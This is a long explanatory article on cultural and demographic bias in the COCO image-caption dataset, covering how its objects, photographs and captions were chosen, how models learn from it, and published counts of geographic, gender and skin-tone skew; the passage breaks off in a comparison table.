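# COCO and cultural and demographic bias in image-caption data

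## COCO, its captions and what models learn from them

COCO, short for Common Objects in Context, is a collection of everyday photographs with labels for the objects in them. Most of the released images also have five short English captions each. Researchers at Microsoft and several American universities published it in 2014 and 2015. They wanted computer vision to move on from single, centred objects to ordinary cluttered scenes, and they hired crowd workers to label the objects and write the captions. COCO soon became the usual dataset for training software to describe pictures and for scoring the descriptions.

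Any image-caption corpus, a collection of images paired with text, can pass cultural or demographic bias on to the models that learn from it. The photographs may come mostly from a few countries or kinds of household, and the captions include only what their writers thought worth mentioning. Anyone auditing such a corpus needs to know what the files contain and how a model uses them.

### What an entry holds

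Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) print one COCO image with its captions and some of its labels in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. The photograph shows a black car in a parking garage, with people and bags around it. The labels include person, backpack and suitcase, each with a box around the object. One person's box is 0.681, 0.242, 0.774, 0.694, which are the left, top, right and bottom edges as fractions of the picture's width and height.

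Five workers described the scene. The first wrote "A group of people standing outside of a black vehicle with various luggage". The second mentioned only a vehicle in an underground car park with bags all around it, and the third wrote "People try to fit all of their luggage in an SUV". The fourth placed the car in a public garage and mentioned a trip. The fifth took it for a van: "Some people with luggage near a van that is transporting it." Two of the five didn't mention the people, and none gave the people's number, age or sex, or the country.

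The copy of COCO on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, lists each image's file name, size, licence code, date, captions and address on the photo-sharing site Flickr. It has no separate field for the location or for information about the people pictured.

Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) report in *Microsoft COCO* that the dataset contains 328,000 images and 2.5 million labelled objects, with an average of 7.7 objects from 3.5 categories per image. They defined 91 categories of things that a four-year-old would easily recognise. The 2014 release has object outlines for only 80 of these, which are the categories in common use. Hats, shoes and eyeglasses were dropped because there were too many of them. Mirrors, windows, doors and street signs were ambiguous and hard to label, plates and desks were confused with bowls and dining tables, and blenders and hair brushes were too rare. These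 omissions are unfortunate for a cultural audit, since headgear, footwear, doors and street signs are among the better clues to where a picture comes from.

Captions cover a smaller set. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, report 413,915 captions for the 82,783 training images of the 2014 release and 202,520 for its 40,504 validation images. They kept the test captions private so that nobody could tune a model to them. For 5,000 randomly chosen test images they collected 40 captions apiece. (*From Show to Tell* (2021), a survey of captioning research, credits all 40,775 test images with 40 captions, which is wrong.)

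That leaves 123,287 images with public captions, which researchers split in different ways. *Visually Dehallucinative Instruction Generation* (2024) gives the image counts for the newer official split, and TensorFlow's *coco_captions* page gives them for the "Karpathy split", which most captioning papers use.

| Division | Training | Validation | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 release | 82,783 | 40,504 | 40,775, captions private |
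| 2017 release | 118,287 | 5,000 | captions private |
| Karpathy split | 82,783, plus 30,504 spare images | 5,000 | 5,000, captions public |

The 5,000 images in the Karpathy test split come from COCO's 2014 validation set, so an audit figure for "the COCO test set" is hard to interpret unless its author specifies the split.

### How models learn from image-text pairs

A captioning model writes a sentence about an image one word at a time. In training, the software turns the image into a list of numbers and feeds these to a network together with the opening of a human caption, such as "A group of people standing outside of a black". The network then assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The next word in the human caption is "vehicle". If the network gave it a probability of 0.2, the penalty is −ln 0.2, about 1.6; at 0.8 it would be about 0.2. The software adjusts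 the network's weights slightly to lower the penalty, then moves on to the next word and the next caption.

Other writers called the same car an SUV or a van, so the network learns to give each word a probability roughly matching how often writers chose it. When it generates a caption, it mostly picks likely words, so it tends to use the majority's wording. Some models can't produce rare words at all. *Image Captioning with Object Detection and Localization* (2017) replaced every word that appeared fewer than five times in the COCO captions with the same "unknown" marker, which left a vocabulary of 10,020 words. If the name of a regional dish appeared only four times, that model could not produce it. Newer models assemble words from fragments and have no such cut-off, but rare words still appear in few of their training captions.

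CLIP, a matching model, writes nothing. It consists of two networks, one for images and one for texts, and each turns its input into a vector. The similarity $s_{ij}$ of image *i* and text *j* is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Training takes a batch of pairs and scores every image against every text. For image *i* the penalty is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

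and a mirror-image term does the same for each text. The penalty falls when the true pair scores above all the mismatched ones. The constant τ, the temperature, sets how sharply. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) gives 0.01 as the value at which CLIP settles, and there a lead of 0.05 in similarity makes one text about 150 times as probable as another. CLIP learns whatever helps to tell the right text from the others in the batch. If the texts hardly ever give the number of people, counting people helps very little.

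A multimodal assistant is a language model with an image network attached. Liu and colleagues built theirs, LLaVA, by joining CLIP's image network to an existing language model with a matrix **W**, which converts image vectors into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the picture as if it were extra words before the user's question. They first trained only **W**, on 595,000 captioned web images, then trained **W** and the language model together on 158,000 samples of questions and answers about images. The objective is again to predict the next word, now given the picture and the question.

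Current assistants keep this structure. In *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*, Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues (2026) first trained the connecting part on 230 million tokens (word fragments and patches of image), then the whole model on 100 billion. After a short stage for new formatting symbols, they finished with 34 billion tokens of instruction data. From the second stage on, only the words of the answers counted towards the penalty, about 4 billion of the 100 billion tokens. A skewed answer from such a model can come from the image network's training, the text used to train the language model or the instruction data.

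### What COCO is for now

Models now learn mostly from web data. The model in *MANZANO* (2025) trained on 2.3 billion image-text pairs, about 3,700 times the roughly 617,000 pairs in COCO's public captions. In *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026), the first stage trains only the connecting parts and uses 150.3 billion tokens. Model-written captions are also replacing some of the web's original wording. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) describes an image network that learns from alt-text, the descriptions that web authors attach to their pictures, followed by a multimodal stage that uses captions rewritten by another model.

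Some models are fine-tuned on COCO, meaning that they get a shorter round of further training on it after their main training. *GRR-CoCa* (2025) reports a captioning and matching model that was trained on 10.4 million image-caption pairs from the web and then fine-tuned on COCO's 591,753 training pairs. *On the modality gap* fine-tunes CLIP on COCO, choosing one of an image's five captions at random each time the image comes up. The paper also states that CLIP's original training data did not include COCO, so COCO can't explain a fault in CLIP before fine-tuning.

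COCO is also used, less visibly, to make instruction data. The version of GPT-4 that wrote LLaVA's 158,000 questions and answers could not take images and worked only from COCO's captions and boxes. It therefore had to omit or invent anything that the five caption writers left out and the 80 categories do not cover. That data is still in use. *Mind-Omni* (2026), on a model that links brain recordings with images and text, describes COCO's captions as too coarse and reports that a newer model expanded them. LLaVA's instruction set went into the same data mixture. Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025), in *FineVision*, assembled 24 million samples from more than 200 public sources. One subset has 118,287 images, exactly the size of COCO's 2017 training set, and another consists of COCO images with newer, machine-written descriptions. Where a source came with captions, they added a request such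 as "Describe this image" before each caption and left the caption unchanged.

COCO photographs are also used to test models. Shapourian and colleagues, who trained partly on FineVision, report 84.3% on RefCOCO, where a model must find the object that a phrase describes in a COCO photograph, and 80.0% on VQA v2.0, a set of questions about COCO photographs. Such scores are hard to interpret when COCO images appear in both the training and test data. Shapourian and colleagues describe FineVision as cleared of images from 66 benchmarks. Wiedmann and colleagues searched for such images and reported 1.02% contamination, but they released the corpus without removing the images they had flagged.

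How much COCO went into the strongest commercial models is unknown. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, but could draw few conclusions about what caused their results because the companies do not publish their training data.

### Four terms

*Representation bias* is a mismatch between the share of a group or region in a dataset and its share in a stated reference population. A claim of representation bias is meaningless without that population, because the same share can be too low for one population and right for another. Suppose half of a gym's members are women, and two of the ten photographs on its wall show women. That 20% is far too low compared with the membership, but it matches the people who use the weights room, where perhaps one in five is a woman.

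*Reporting bias* is the gap between what is true of an image and what people mention when they describe it. Kamath and colleagues point out that the phrase "green banana" is more common than "yellow banana", because people assume bananas are yellow and don't mention it.

Chen and colleagues estimate the probability *p* that a caption writer uses a certain word when the thing it names is in the picture. If writers act independently and with the same *p*, the chance that five captions in a row omit the thing is $(1-p)^5$, about one in three when *p* is 0.2. To estimate *p*, they take *k* captions per image and collect one more. If the thing appears in a fraction *q* of images, the expected number of captions per image that contain the word is *kpq*, and the expected number that contain it and are matched by the extra caption is $kp^2q$. Dividing the second number by the first gives *p*. The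 estimate is high for "elephant" and low for "bright".

However, the estimate cannot account for objects that every caption writer leaves out. For example, a clock might appear in 100 photographs. In 30 it fills the frame and everyone mentions it, while in the other 70 it hangs in the background and nobody does. The extra caption then always agrees with the others, so the estimate of *p* is 1 when the true rate is 0.3. Researchers can find these omissions using the object labels, at least for the 80 categories, because the labelling workers marked objects whether or not a caption mentioned them.

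An *affordance* is an action that an object or place makes possible for a particular agent. For example, a low wall lets an adult sit and a toddler climb. One test that Shapourian and colleagues ran has affordance items, such as pointing to the object you would use to open a bottle.

*Scene knowledge* is what a viewer knows about a depicted place beyond the objects in it: its type, its use and what happens there. The objects in the garage photograph are car, people and bags, but a viewer who has used such a garage also knows that drivers leave their cars there for hours and often pay on the way out. COCO's captions include little of this knowledge. Their writers were told to leave out unimportant details and anything that might have happened before or after.

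### Three separate questions

A model might describe a bride in a red sari as "a woman in a red dress" for several reasons. The training data may have contained no such weddings. It may have contained many, but the caption writers did not recognise them or did not mention them. Or the captions may have identified them, and the model still produced the more common phrase. The fix depends on whether the problem lies in who and what is pictured, how people describe it, or what the model does with the data. The first needs different photographs, the second different captions, and the third a change in training.

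Kamath and colleagues separated the effect of the instructions from that of the photographs by having people caption the same 100 COCO photographs under different instructions. With COCO's original wording, 23% of the captions contained a real count of something and 2% said anything about what came before or after. When the instructions asked for such things, the figures were 39% and 44%. Because the photographs were the same, they cannot explain the change. With 100 captions per condition, the increase in counting is only a rough estimate, but the jump from 2% to 44% is far too large to be due to chance.

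They also tested how captions affect a model's behaviour by fine-tuning a later version of LLaVA on about 26,000 samples, once with counting in 6.9% of them and once with counting in 39%. On a counting test that people answer perfectly, the models scored 50.7% and 54.4%. Increasing the share of counting more than fivefold raised the score by less than four percentage points, so a model's behaviour can't be inferred directly from its training captions.

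An auditor does best to begin with the photographs, because every later rate needs a denominator. For example, nobody can say how often captions leave out head coverings without knowing how many pictures show one. The auditor then examines the captions, comparing them on the same images where possible, and finally compares the model's output with both the photographs and the captions. With a closed commercial model, the auditor can only show it well-chosen pictures and record its mistakes, and cannot tell from them whether the photographs, captions or training caused them. All three steps are possible for COCO, but its records name no countries, so the audit starts with finding out where the photographs came from.

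## Tracing where COCO's pictures and captions came from

COCO's makers first chose a list of objects, then searched for photographs containing them, and finally hired people to write captions. The captions therefore cover only photographs that turned up in searches for the listed objects.

### Choosing the objects

Lin and colleagues wanted things that a worker could outline one by one, so they left out sky, grass and other materials without clear edges. They also kept to everyday names, "dog" rather than "German shepherd". PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark for object recognition, supplied 20 categories. Others came from the 1,200 most frequent English words for visible objects, for which the paper cites Sitton's *Spelling Sourcebook*, a 1996 teaching manual. Finally, several children aged 4 to 8 named every object they could see, indoors and outdoors. The paper doesn't give the number of children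 or the country they lived in. (Its appendix tells the story a little differently, crediting the research databases WordNet, LabelMe and SUN along with the children.)

The resulting 271 candidates include bacon, pancakes, muffins, a dollar bill and field goal posts, but not rice, chopsticks or a rickshaw. Nobody had proposed those last three, so the makers never voted on them.

The co-authors, all from American universities or Microsoft, then scored each candidate from 1 to 5 based on how common it was, how useful it was, and how much it differed from the rest. Since they also wanted similar numbers of animals, vehicles, furniture and so on, a high score did not guarantee a place. Bread was left out despite ranking 31st, while the hot dog was included at 101st.

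Lin and colleagues also removed categories for which they had trouble finding more than 5,000 instances. This rule probably matters more for a cultural audit than the voting does. Passing it depended on how often people uploaded photographs of an object under a name the searcher knew, so an object in every kitchen of a large country could still fail. They exempted all 20 PASCAL VOC categories for compatibility.

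An object that isn't on COCO's list of categories can still appear in the photographs and captions, but it has no label, so nobody can count it without looking at the pictures again.

### Searching Flickr

A search for "dog" on Flickr mostly returns large, centred dogs. Lin and colleagues found that "dog + car" returned messier pictures, often with many other objects in them, so they searched for pairs. They also paired objects with scenes. From SUN, a collection of photographs sorted by type of place, they took 40 scenes that often contained the objects they were after:

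- Indoor: library, church, office, restaurant, kitchen, living room, bathroom, factory, campus, bedroom, child's room, dining room, auditorium, shop, home, hotel, classroom, cafeteria, hospital room, food court.
- Outdoor: beach, river, forest, mountain, valley, village, farm, market, garden, yard, park, playground, swimming pool, street, plaza, parking lot, gas station, railway, harbor, lighthouse.

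COCO's list of scenes includes a church but no mosque, temple or shrine. It also includes villages, markets and farms, so it is not confined to rich suburbs. The way the scenes were chosen seems more of a problem than any single omission. A scene qualified by containing objects already on COCO's object list, so any slant in the choice of objects carried over into the choice of scenes.

These searches depended on the words that photographers had attached to their pictures. If someone in Jakarta tags a photograph "anjing" and "mobil", the Indonesian words for dog and car, a search for "dog + car" won't find it. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) compares Flickr's top results for the same word in English and Hindi. The paper is mainly about how well commercial systems recognise household items in richer and poorer homes. The pictures for "wedding"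 looked clearly different from those for "शादी", as did those for "spices" and "मसाले". The comparison is only a demonstration, because the paper prints a selection of results and doesn't measure the differences. It also can't separate the effect of language from that of place, because people who tag in Hindi mostly photograph Indian weddings.

For an auditor the distinction hardly matters, because an English search misses those weddings either way. Much larger evidence of the same kind comes from the web. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, worked out the country for captions describing 20 common things, such as houses and roads, in Re-LAION, a huge collection of web images with their alt-text. South America accounted for 1.8% of the English captions that named a place and 26.4% of the Spanish ones.

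Lin and colleagues took at most five photographs by one photographer from any short stretch of time. This kept one person from filling a category, but countries with many amateur photographers could still be overrepresented. When a search for a pair of objects returned too few pictures, they searched for the single object instead. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, then looked through grids of 128 candidates and removed the neat, centred shots. Neither the paper nor the released files record how many pictures each search contributed, so nobody can work out which searches caused most of the skew.

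### Writing the captions

The caption writers also came from Mechanical Turk. Chen and colleagues gave them seven instructions. Workers had to describe all the important parts of the scene and use at least eight words. They were told not to begin with "There is", give people proper names, or describe unimportant details, what a person might say, or anything before or after the moment shown.

The instructions don't define "important". *On the use of human reference data for evaluating automatic image descriptions* (2020) attributes part of the wide variation in such captions to the task's failure to specify what the descriptions were for. Someone describing a procession for a blind newspaper reader would try to name the festival, while someone told only to describe the important parts may well write only "people walking down a street with flags".

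The rule against proper names covers people only, so a worker was free to write "Mumbai" or "Diwali". But workers had little to go on except the picture, so they could only guess at a place or festival they did not recognise. Chen and colleagues report nothing about the workers' number, countries, ages or first languages, so it is unknown how many would have recognised either. The claim that Americans wrote COCO's captions rests on an assumption about Mechanical Turk in general, and COCO's records cannot confirm it.

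Kamath and colleagues searched all of COCO's captions for keywords, then read a sample of the matches to see how many were genuine. They estimate that 10.4% of the captions contain a real count and only 0.1% say that one thing happens before or after another. Dropping the instructions' ban on describing the past or future would probably not have raised the second figure much on its own, because the figure is only 0.2% for the alt-text in LAION, whose writers had no such instructions.

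### What the writers left out and what they guessed

Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, compared COCO's captions with its object labels for 73 kinds of object. For each kind, they calculated how often the captions failed to mention the object in images where labelling workers had marked it. The most often omitted object appeared in the captions about half as often as in the pictures. For many kinds, most of the unmentioned objects were small or medium-sized in the frame, so simple inattention to the background may explain much of the omission.

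Misra and colleagues also asked whether omissions follow a pattern that software can learn. They split the prediction of a word into two parts:

$$h(\text{mentioned} \mid I) = \sum_{z \in \{0,1\}} r(\text{mentioned} \mid z, I)\, v(z \mid I)$$

Here *v* is the probability that the thing is visible in image *I* (*z* = 1) or not (*z* = 0), and *r* is the probability that people mention it in each case. Suppose a bicycle leaning on a wall is visible with probability 0.9, and people mention it with probability 0.3 if it is visible and never if it isn't. Then *h* is 0.27. An ordinary classifier trained on captions learns only the 0.27, so it will tend to predict that there is no bicycle.

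They tested this on the 1,000 most common words in COCO's captions. The split model reached a mean average precision of 36.3 at predicting which words the captions would use, where 100 would mean that, for every word, it ranked all the images whose captions used the word above all the others. An ordinary model scored 34.0, and one with the same number of extra parameters but no split scored 33.8. The gain is modest, but it came from the split, not the extra parameters. Omission is therefore at least partly regular, and a model trained on the captions can learn it.

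The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the labelling workers also missed things, so the count leaves out anything that both they and the caption writers overlooked. When seven of COCO's co-authors labelled images themselves, each found only 65% to 80% of the categories that at least one of them had marked. The second weakness is more serious for studying cultural and demographic bias. The labels cover bicycles and bananas but not head coverings, festivals or skin colour, so the comparison can't show whether caption writers leave those out.

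Caption writers also add details that the picture doesn't show. *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (van Miltenburg, 2016) examines a collection made much like COCO, with five crowdsourced captions for each of about 30,000 Flickr photographs. In one picture, a blond woman and a bald man with folded arms stand looking at each other. Four of the five captions add something that isn't visible, and three of those make the man her boss or manager. van Miltenburg found unsupported guesses about six things: what people are doing, their ethnicity, the event, their purpose, their relationship and their job or status. Writers called dark-skinned people African-American wherever the picture was taken, and assumed that adults near children were their parents. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) reports similar guesses by Dutch and German workers.

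Mentioning race only for some people is a subtler bias, and van Miltenburg counted it for babies. Among 697 images with the word "baby" in a caption, captions mentioned race for 5 of 504 white babies (1%), 3 of 66 Asian babies (4.5%) and 4 of 36 black babies (11%). The last two rates rest on seven images and could easily be off by half, but a gap this wide between white babies and the others is unlikely to be chance. The search only caught set phrases such as "Asian baby", so the true rates may be higher for every group. Writers treated white as the default, but the search found no mention of race for more than nine in ten of the Asian and black babies.

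COCO has no equivalent count for race. For gender, *REVISE* (2020), which presents a tool for measuring bias in image collections, examines COCO images whose captions give a person's gender even though the person is tiny or a face detector finds no face. The captions describe the person as male in 77% of these images. Some of those guesses were surely reasonable, since a viewer can often recognise a man from behind. The figure would be more informative alongside the male share among people with clearly visible faces, because COCO may simply contain more men.

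### Locating the photographs

COCO includes a Flickr address for each released photograph, and Flickr stores a location for some photographs. DeVries and colleagues retrieved these locations through Flickr's programming interface and plotted them beside a map of world population. They did the same for the Flickr images in ImageNet and Open Images, two other large collections. All three severely undersample Africa, India, China and South-East Asia.

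The paper published the maps without country shares and did not report how many COCO photographs had a location. The maps show that COCO has far too few pictures from India for India's population, but not whether India has a tenth of its proportional share or a third.

Nobody seems to have published a full count by country since. Basu and colleagues (2026) cite earlier studies for COCO and count other collections themselves. *REVISE* comes closest. It uses Flickr locations for a subset of COCO and finds that 85.5% of the images of lighter-skinned people come from North America and Europe, against 58.2% for darker-skinned people. The share for both groups combined should lie between those figures. Roughly one person in six lives on those two continents, so even the lower figure is more than three times their share of the world's population. These figures cover only pictures that have both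 a location and a person whose skin tone someone has labelled.

Better counts exist for similar datasets. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) used web addresses and surrounding text to identify a country for about 2 million of the 9 million pictures in Open Images. Of these, 32% came from the United States, 2% from India and 1% from China, and six countries in North America and Europe together supplied 60%. They could locate a smaller portion of ImageNet, of which about 45% was American, 2.1% Indian and 1% Chinese. When they showed an ImageNet classifier pictures of bridegrooms chosen by people in Hyderabad, it was liable to label them chain mail. COCO's pictures came from English searches on the same website that Open Images used, so its percentages are probably not very different from those of Open Images, but they remain unknown.

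Every count of this kind covers only the photographs whose locations can be recovered, and those are not a random sample. Naggita, LaChance and Xiang (2023), in *Flickr Africa*, searched Flickr for the name of each African country. "South Africa" returned 513,082 images and "Rwanda" 250,469, but 25% of the South African results had a location, against 7% of the Rwandan ones. South Africa therefore leads by about two to one among all the results, but by more than seven to one among those with a location. If COCO's photographs have similar gaps, a map of them could exaggerate the differences between countries several times over. Users can also edit or delete a photograph's location, and a photograph that its owner has removed since 2014 can't be looked up at all.

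Knowing where a picture was taken doesn't establish whether a local or a visitor took it. Naggita and colleagues compared locations with photographers' profiles and found that foreigners had taken most of the African images they analysed, while locals had taken most of the images from the European countries they checked. *REVISE* reports a similar pattern in YFCC100M, a very large set of Flickr photographs, where countries with few pictures often have captions in a foreign language. It also compared locals' and tourists' pictures and found no notable visual differences, so this test doesn't support the plausible worry that visitors photograph a country differently.

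An auditor could instead try to infer the country from the caption. Basu and colleagues do this for web collections, using a language model to pick out place names and a gazetteer to match them to countries. On a test set of 5,000 web captions, 91% of the countries the method named were right, and it found 93% of those it should have. In the three collections they studied, the United States, Britain and Canada together account for 48% of the located images, and Africa accounts for 3.8%. But 55% of Re-LAION's English captions name no place, and the share is 83% for kitchens, so the method is weakest for home interiors, where living conditions show most clearly.

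A caption that names a country also doesn't guarantee that the image shows life there. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) counted country names in an older web collection and found that China was mentioned most often, but only 23% of those images showed a person. The share for the United States was 36%, which moved it from third place to first when only images with people were counted. Counting country names is nearly useless for COCO, because its caption writers didn't know where the photographs came from and seldom had reason to name a place.

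### Choosing a population to compare with

Once an auditor has a region's share of the pictures, the usual measure is a representation ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{region's share of the dataset}}{\text{region's share of the reference population}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the region has its proportional share, and 0.5 means half of it.

In a hypothetical collection of 20,000 photographs with a known location, 400, or 2%, come from one region. Suppose this region has 16% of the world's people, 8% of internet users and 2.5% of Flickr users, and that only 7% of its photographs have a known location, against 25% elsewhere, which is about the gap between Rwanda and South Africa. The 400 then represent about 5,700 photographs and the other 19,600 represent 78,400, so the region's true share is 6.8%.

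| Reference population (all numbers invented) | Region's share | Ratio from located photographs | Ratio after correcting for missing locations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World population | 16% | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Internet users | 8% | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Flickr users | 2.5% | 0.80 | 2.72 |

The same 400 photographs can make the region look almost absent or heavily overrepresented, depending on the comparison group. Each ratio is correct but suits a different purpose. World population is the right comparison for building a tool that describes pictures for people everywhere. Flickr users are the right comparison for judging whether the dataset's makers worsened the imbalance, because the makers couldn't collect photographs that nobody had uploaded.

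The uncorrected column also shows where the region lost its share. The share halves between world population and internet users (8/16), falls by more than two thirds between internet users and Flickr users (2.5/8), and falls by another fifth during collection (2/2.5). In this example, better search terms would recover only that last fifth, and the makers would have to look beyond Flickr for the rest.

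*Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses 4.2 million photographs with known locations from YFCC100M, a Flickr dataset, all published between 2004 and 2014. Africa has 1.6% of them, South America 4.2% and Asia 12.1%. These are shares of photographs rather than of users, but the period suits COCO well. Africa has about 18% of the world's people, so if COCO matched Flickr's 1.6%, it would still give Africa less than a tenth of its share by population.

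Population isn't always the right comparison, since a landlocked country should not have many beaches. Basu and colleagues compare pictures of beaches, hotels, cars and five other things with estimates of where those things are. They call a country overrepresented if it has at least 1.5 times its expected share, and underrepresented if it has less than two thirds of it. In Re-LAION, averaged over the eight things, 34% of countries are underrepresented and 32% are overrepresented. The United States is consistently overrepresented, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti are often underrepresented. The cut-off of 1.5 is a choice, and earlier work on language models used 3.

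A country with a good ratio can still have a narrow selection of pictures. Norway has more pictures than Mexico in Re-LAION, but Basu and colleagues found that Norway's are less varied. Most of them show mountains, scenic views and bridges.

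## Counting who appears in the pictures

COCO has no labels for the age, gender or skin colour of the people pictured, so an auditor has to get them another way. The captions often include a word like "man" or "girl", which an auditor can search for at no cost. Paid workers can look at each person and choose a label, or a trained classifier can label millions of pictures.

All three methods give perceived traits, which are guesses from appearance. *REVISE* points out that an image reveals neither a person's gender identity nor the sex assigned at birth, and calls skin tone "a poor proxy for race". A woman from Chennai and a woman from Accra may have the same skin tone but are unlikely to describe themselves as the same race. This matters less for an audit of captions, because the caption writers also had only appearance to go on. But none of the three methods can establish how many non-binary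 people COCO shows.

### Gender words in captions

*REVISE* counts a COCO image as male if at least one caption contains "man" and none contains "woman", and as female if the reverse is true.

*Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* (2019) found that COCO's caption writers often guessed a person's gender from the context when the person's appearance gave too few cues, and that some of their gender words are wrong. An auditor who uses those words as labels can't tell which ones were guesses.

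Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, compared gender labels derived from captions for 5,413 images with labels from workers who looked at the people. The two agreed on 66.3% of the images and contradicted each other on 1.4%. The other 32.3% had no reliable single gender, for example because the person was too small or the image showed both men and women. When both methods gave a gender, they matched about 98% of the time. Coverage was much worse. Workers labelled 10,780 images with a single gender, and the caption-derived labels were right for only 3,591 of those. Adding words such as "boy" and "lady" to the rule for deriving gender from captions helped, but every version still missed or mislabelled many images.

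### Human labels for COCO

Zhao and colleagues selected every person in the 2014 validation images whose bounding box covered at least 5,500 pixels, roughly a 74-pixel square. This gave them 28,315 people in 15,762 images. Mechanical Turk workers labelled each boxed person as male, female or "unsure". They also rated skin colour from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest) on the Fitzpatrick scale, which a dermatologist devised to describe how skin reacts to the sun.

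Three workers labelled each person. Workers had to have completed over 1,000 tasks with 98% accepted, and in each batch of 50 pictures they had to label correctly five with known answers. The majority label was used, but if one worker chose male and another female, the person was recorded as "no consensus".

| Perceived trait | Share of the 28,315 people |
| --- | --- |
| Male | 47.4% |
| Female | 23.7% |
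| Gender unsure or no consensus | 28.8% |
| Lighter skin (types 1–3) | 61.0% |
| Darker skin (types 4–6) | 8.1% |
| Skin colour unsure or no consensus | about 31% |

Men outnumber women in COCO 2.0 to 1, and lighter-skinned people outnumber darker-skinned people 7.5 to 1. Types 5 and 6 on the Fitzpatrick skin-colour scale make up only 3.6%. No census records Fitzpatrick types, so nobody can calculate an exact representation ratio for skin colour. But India and Africa alone have over a third of the world's people, and most of them would probably fall into types 4 to 6. Those three types make up only 12% of the people in COCO with a skin-colour label.

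The skews in gender and skin tone also compound. Zhao and colleagues gave each image the label of its largest person, or "both" if a second person of the other gender was more than half that size. Images of lighter-skinned people were 52.8% male and 25.7% female, while those of darker-skinned people were 65.1% male and 20.6% female. Only 226 images, or 1.4%, were of darker-skinned women, and images of lighter-skinned men were 23 times as common.

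*REVISE* found that captions describe the person as male in 77% of the gendered images where the person is tiny or has no detectable face. The male share in Zhao and colleagues' labelled images is lower, at 69%, so caption writers may lean towards "man" when they can't tell, though distant figures such as surfers may really be men more often.

The skin colour labels are less reliable than the gender labels. Workers rarely contradicted each other on gender, and when they did, it was mostly over children, hidden faces and people whose looks went against stereotype, such as women with short hair. On skin colour, two workers labelling the same person differed by about 0.87 of a type on average, so the split into lighter and darker is much more reliable than the six skin types.

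The workers were 77.1% white and 63.2% male. To see whether this affected the labels, Zhao and colleagues compared the ratings of pairs of workers. Ratings differed by an average of 0.870 of a skin type in pairs of the same race and 0.857 in pairs of different races, so they concluded that a different workforce would have given similar labels. This test isn't very sensitive, though. If one group rated everyone a fifth of a type darker, the average difference in pairs of different races would grow by only about 0.015, which is close to the margin of error.

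### Skin colour and the wording of captions

Zhao and colleagues searched the training captions for race words, checking ambiguous ones such as "white" by hand. They estimate that writers named race 0.03% of the time for people who appear white and 0.54% for people who appear Black. This estimate is cruder than van Miltenburg's count for babies because it combines captions from the training set with skin-colour shares from the validation set, but an 18-fold difference would remain even if the figures were well off. In 26.9% of the cases where writers called someone white, they also mentioned a person of another race. A list of profane words matched 0.40% of the training captions, and the matches included racial, homophobic and sexist slurs.

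Other differences in wording are harder to interpret because the pictures differ too. Sinks, potted plants and toothbrushes appear with lighter-skinned people over 13 times as often as with darker-skinned people, who tend to be pictured outdoors. Zhao and colleagues therefore blanked out all the people and matched each image of a darker-skinned person with the most similar image of a lighter-skinned person. They kept the closest 40% of the pairs, 876 images in all.

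They then trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart. The score is the chance, in per cent, that a classifier ranks a random darker image above a random lighter one, so guessing gets 50. On the blanked images the classifier scored 44.7, no better than guessing. On the captions, classifiers did better:

| Captions written by | Score from overall meaning | Score from 100 common words |
| --- | --- | --- |
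| People | 68.9 | 61.8 |
| Three older models | 52.2–55.8 | 62.8–65.9 |
| Three newer models | 54.0–56.3 | 64.4–68.0 |

Human captions were also slightly more positive for lighter-skinned people, 0.073 against 0.059 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The matched pictures could still differ in ways that a good caption should mention, because blanking out a person also removes their clothes, posture and much of what they are doing. Differences between the captions therefore don't by themselves show that people describe the same scene differently depending on skin colour. In the human captions, the words most predictive of darker skin included "cat", "clock" and "tennis", and those most predictive of lighter skin included "train" and "cake". These look to me like leftover differences between the pictures, and the race words are better evidence of biased description.

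All six models in the table were trained on COCO. Four of them scored 1.9 to 3.2 points higher on images of lighter-skinned people by CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches the human ones. Their overall scores were between 94 and 120, so the difference is small. The difference disappeared under SPICE, which measures whether the caption has the right objects and attributes. One newer model, Transformer, used racial or cultural words in 14 captions, and the human captions for 10 of those images had none. It described people watching a horse and carriage as "a group of indians".

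Zhao and colleagues conclude that bias is increasing as models improve, but their evidence is weak. The gap in CIDEr score between images of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people was 2.7 points for the older model Att2in and 3.0 for the best model, Oscar, but Att2in's gap was larger as a share of its overall score. The error margins also cover only the variation from retraining the models, and would be wider if they allowed for a different sample of the roughly 1,100 images of darker-skinned people.

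### Is web data more skewed than COCO?

In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023) tested the common expectation that data scraped from the web is worse than a hand-made collection. They used Conceptual Captions, a Google collection of about 3.3 million web images with alt-text. Software drew boxes around the people it detected, and the researchers discarded boxes that held no person or more than one. Three Mechanical Turk workers then labelled each of the remaining 35,347 people. When labelling age, gender, skin tone and ethnicity, the workers saw only the cropped person, so that the surroundings couldn't influence them.

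Garcia and colleagues report agreement between workers as kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.89 for gender, 0.44 for age and 0.41 for ethnicity. For skin tone, it was 0.24 with six skin types and 0.59 with two. Of the 84 workers, 73.8% were American, and that shared background may have raised the agreement on ethnicity.

They conclude that Conceptual Captions is more unbalanced than COCO because it has larger gaps in percentage points. The ratios point the other way:

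| | COCO | Conceptual Captions |
| --- | --- | --- |
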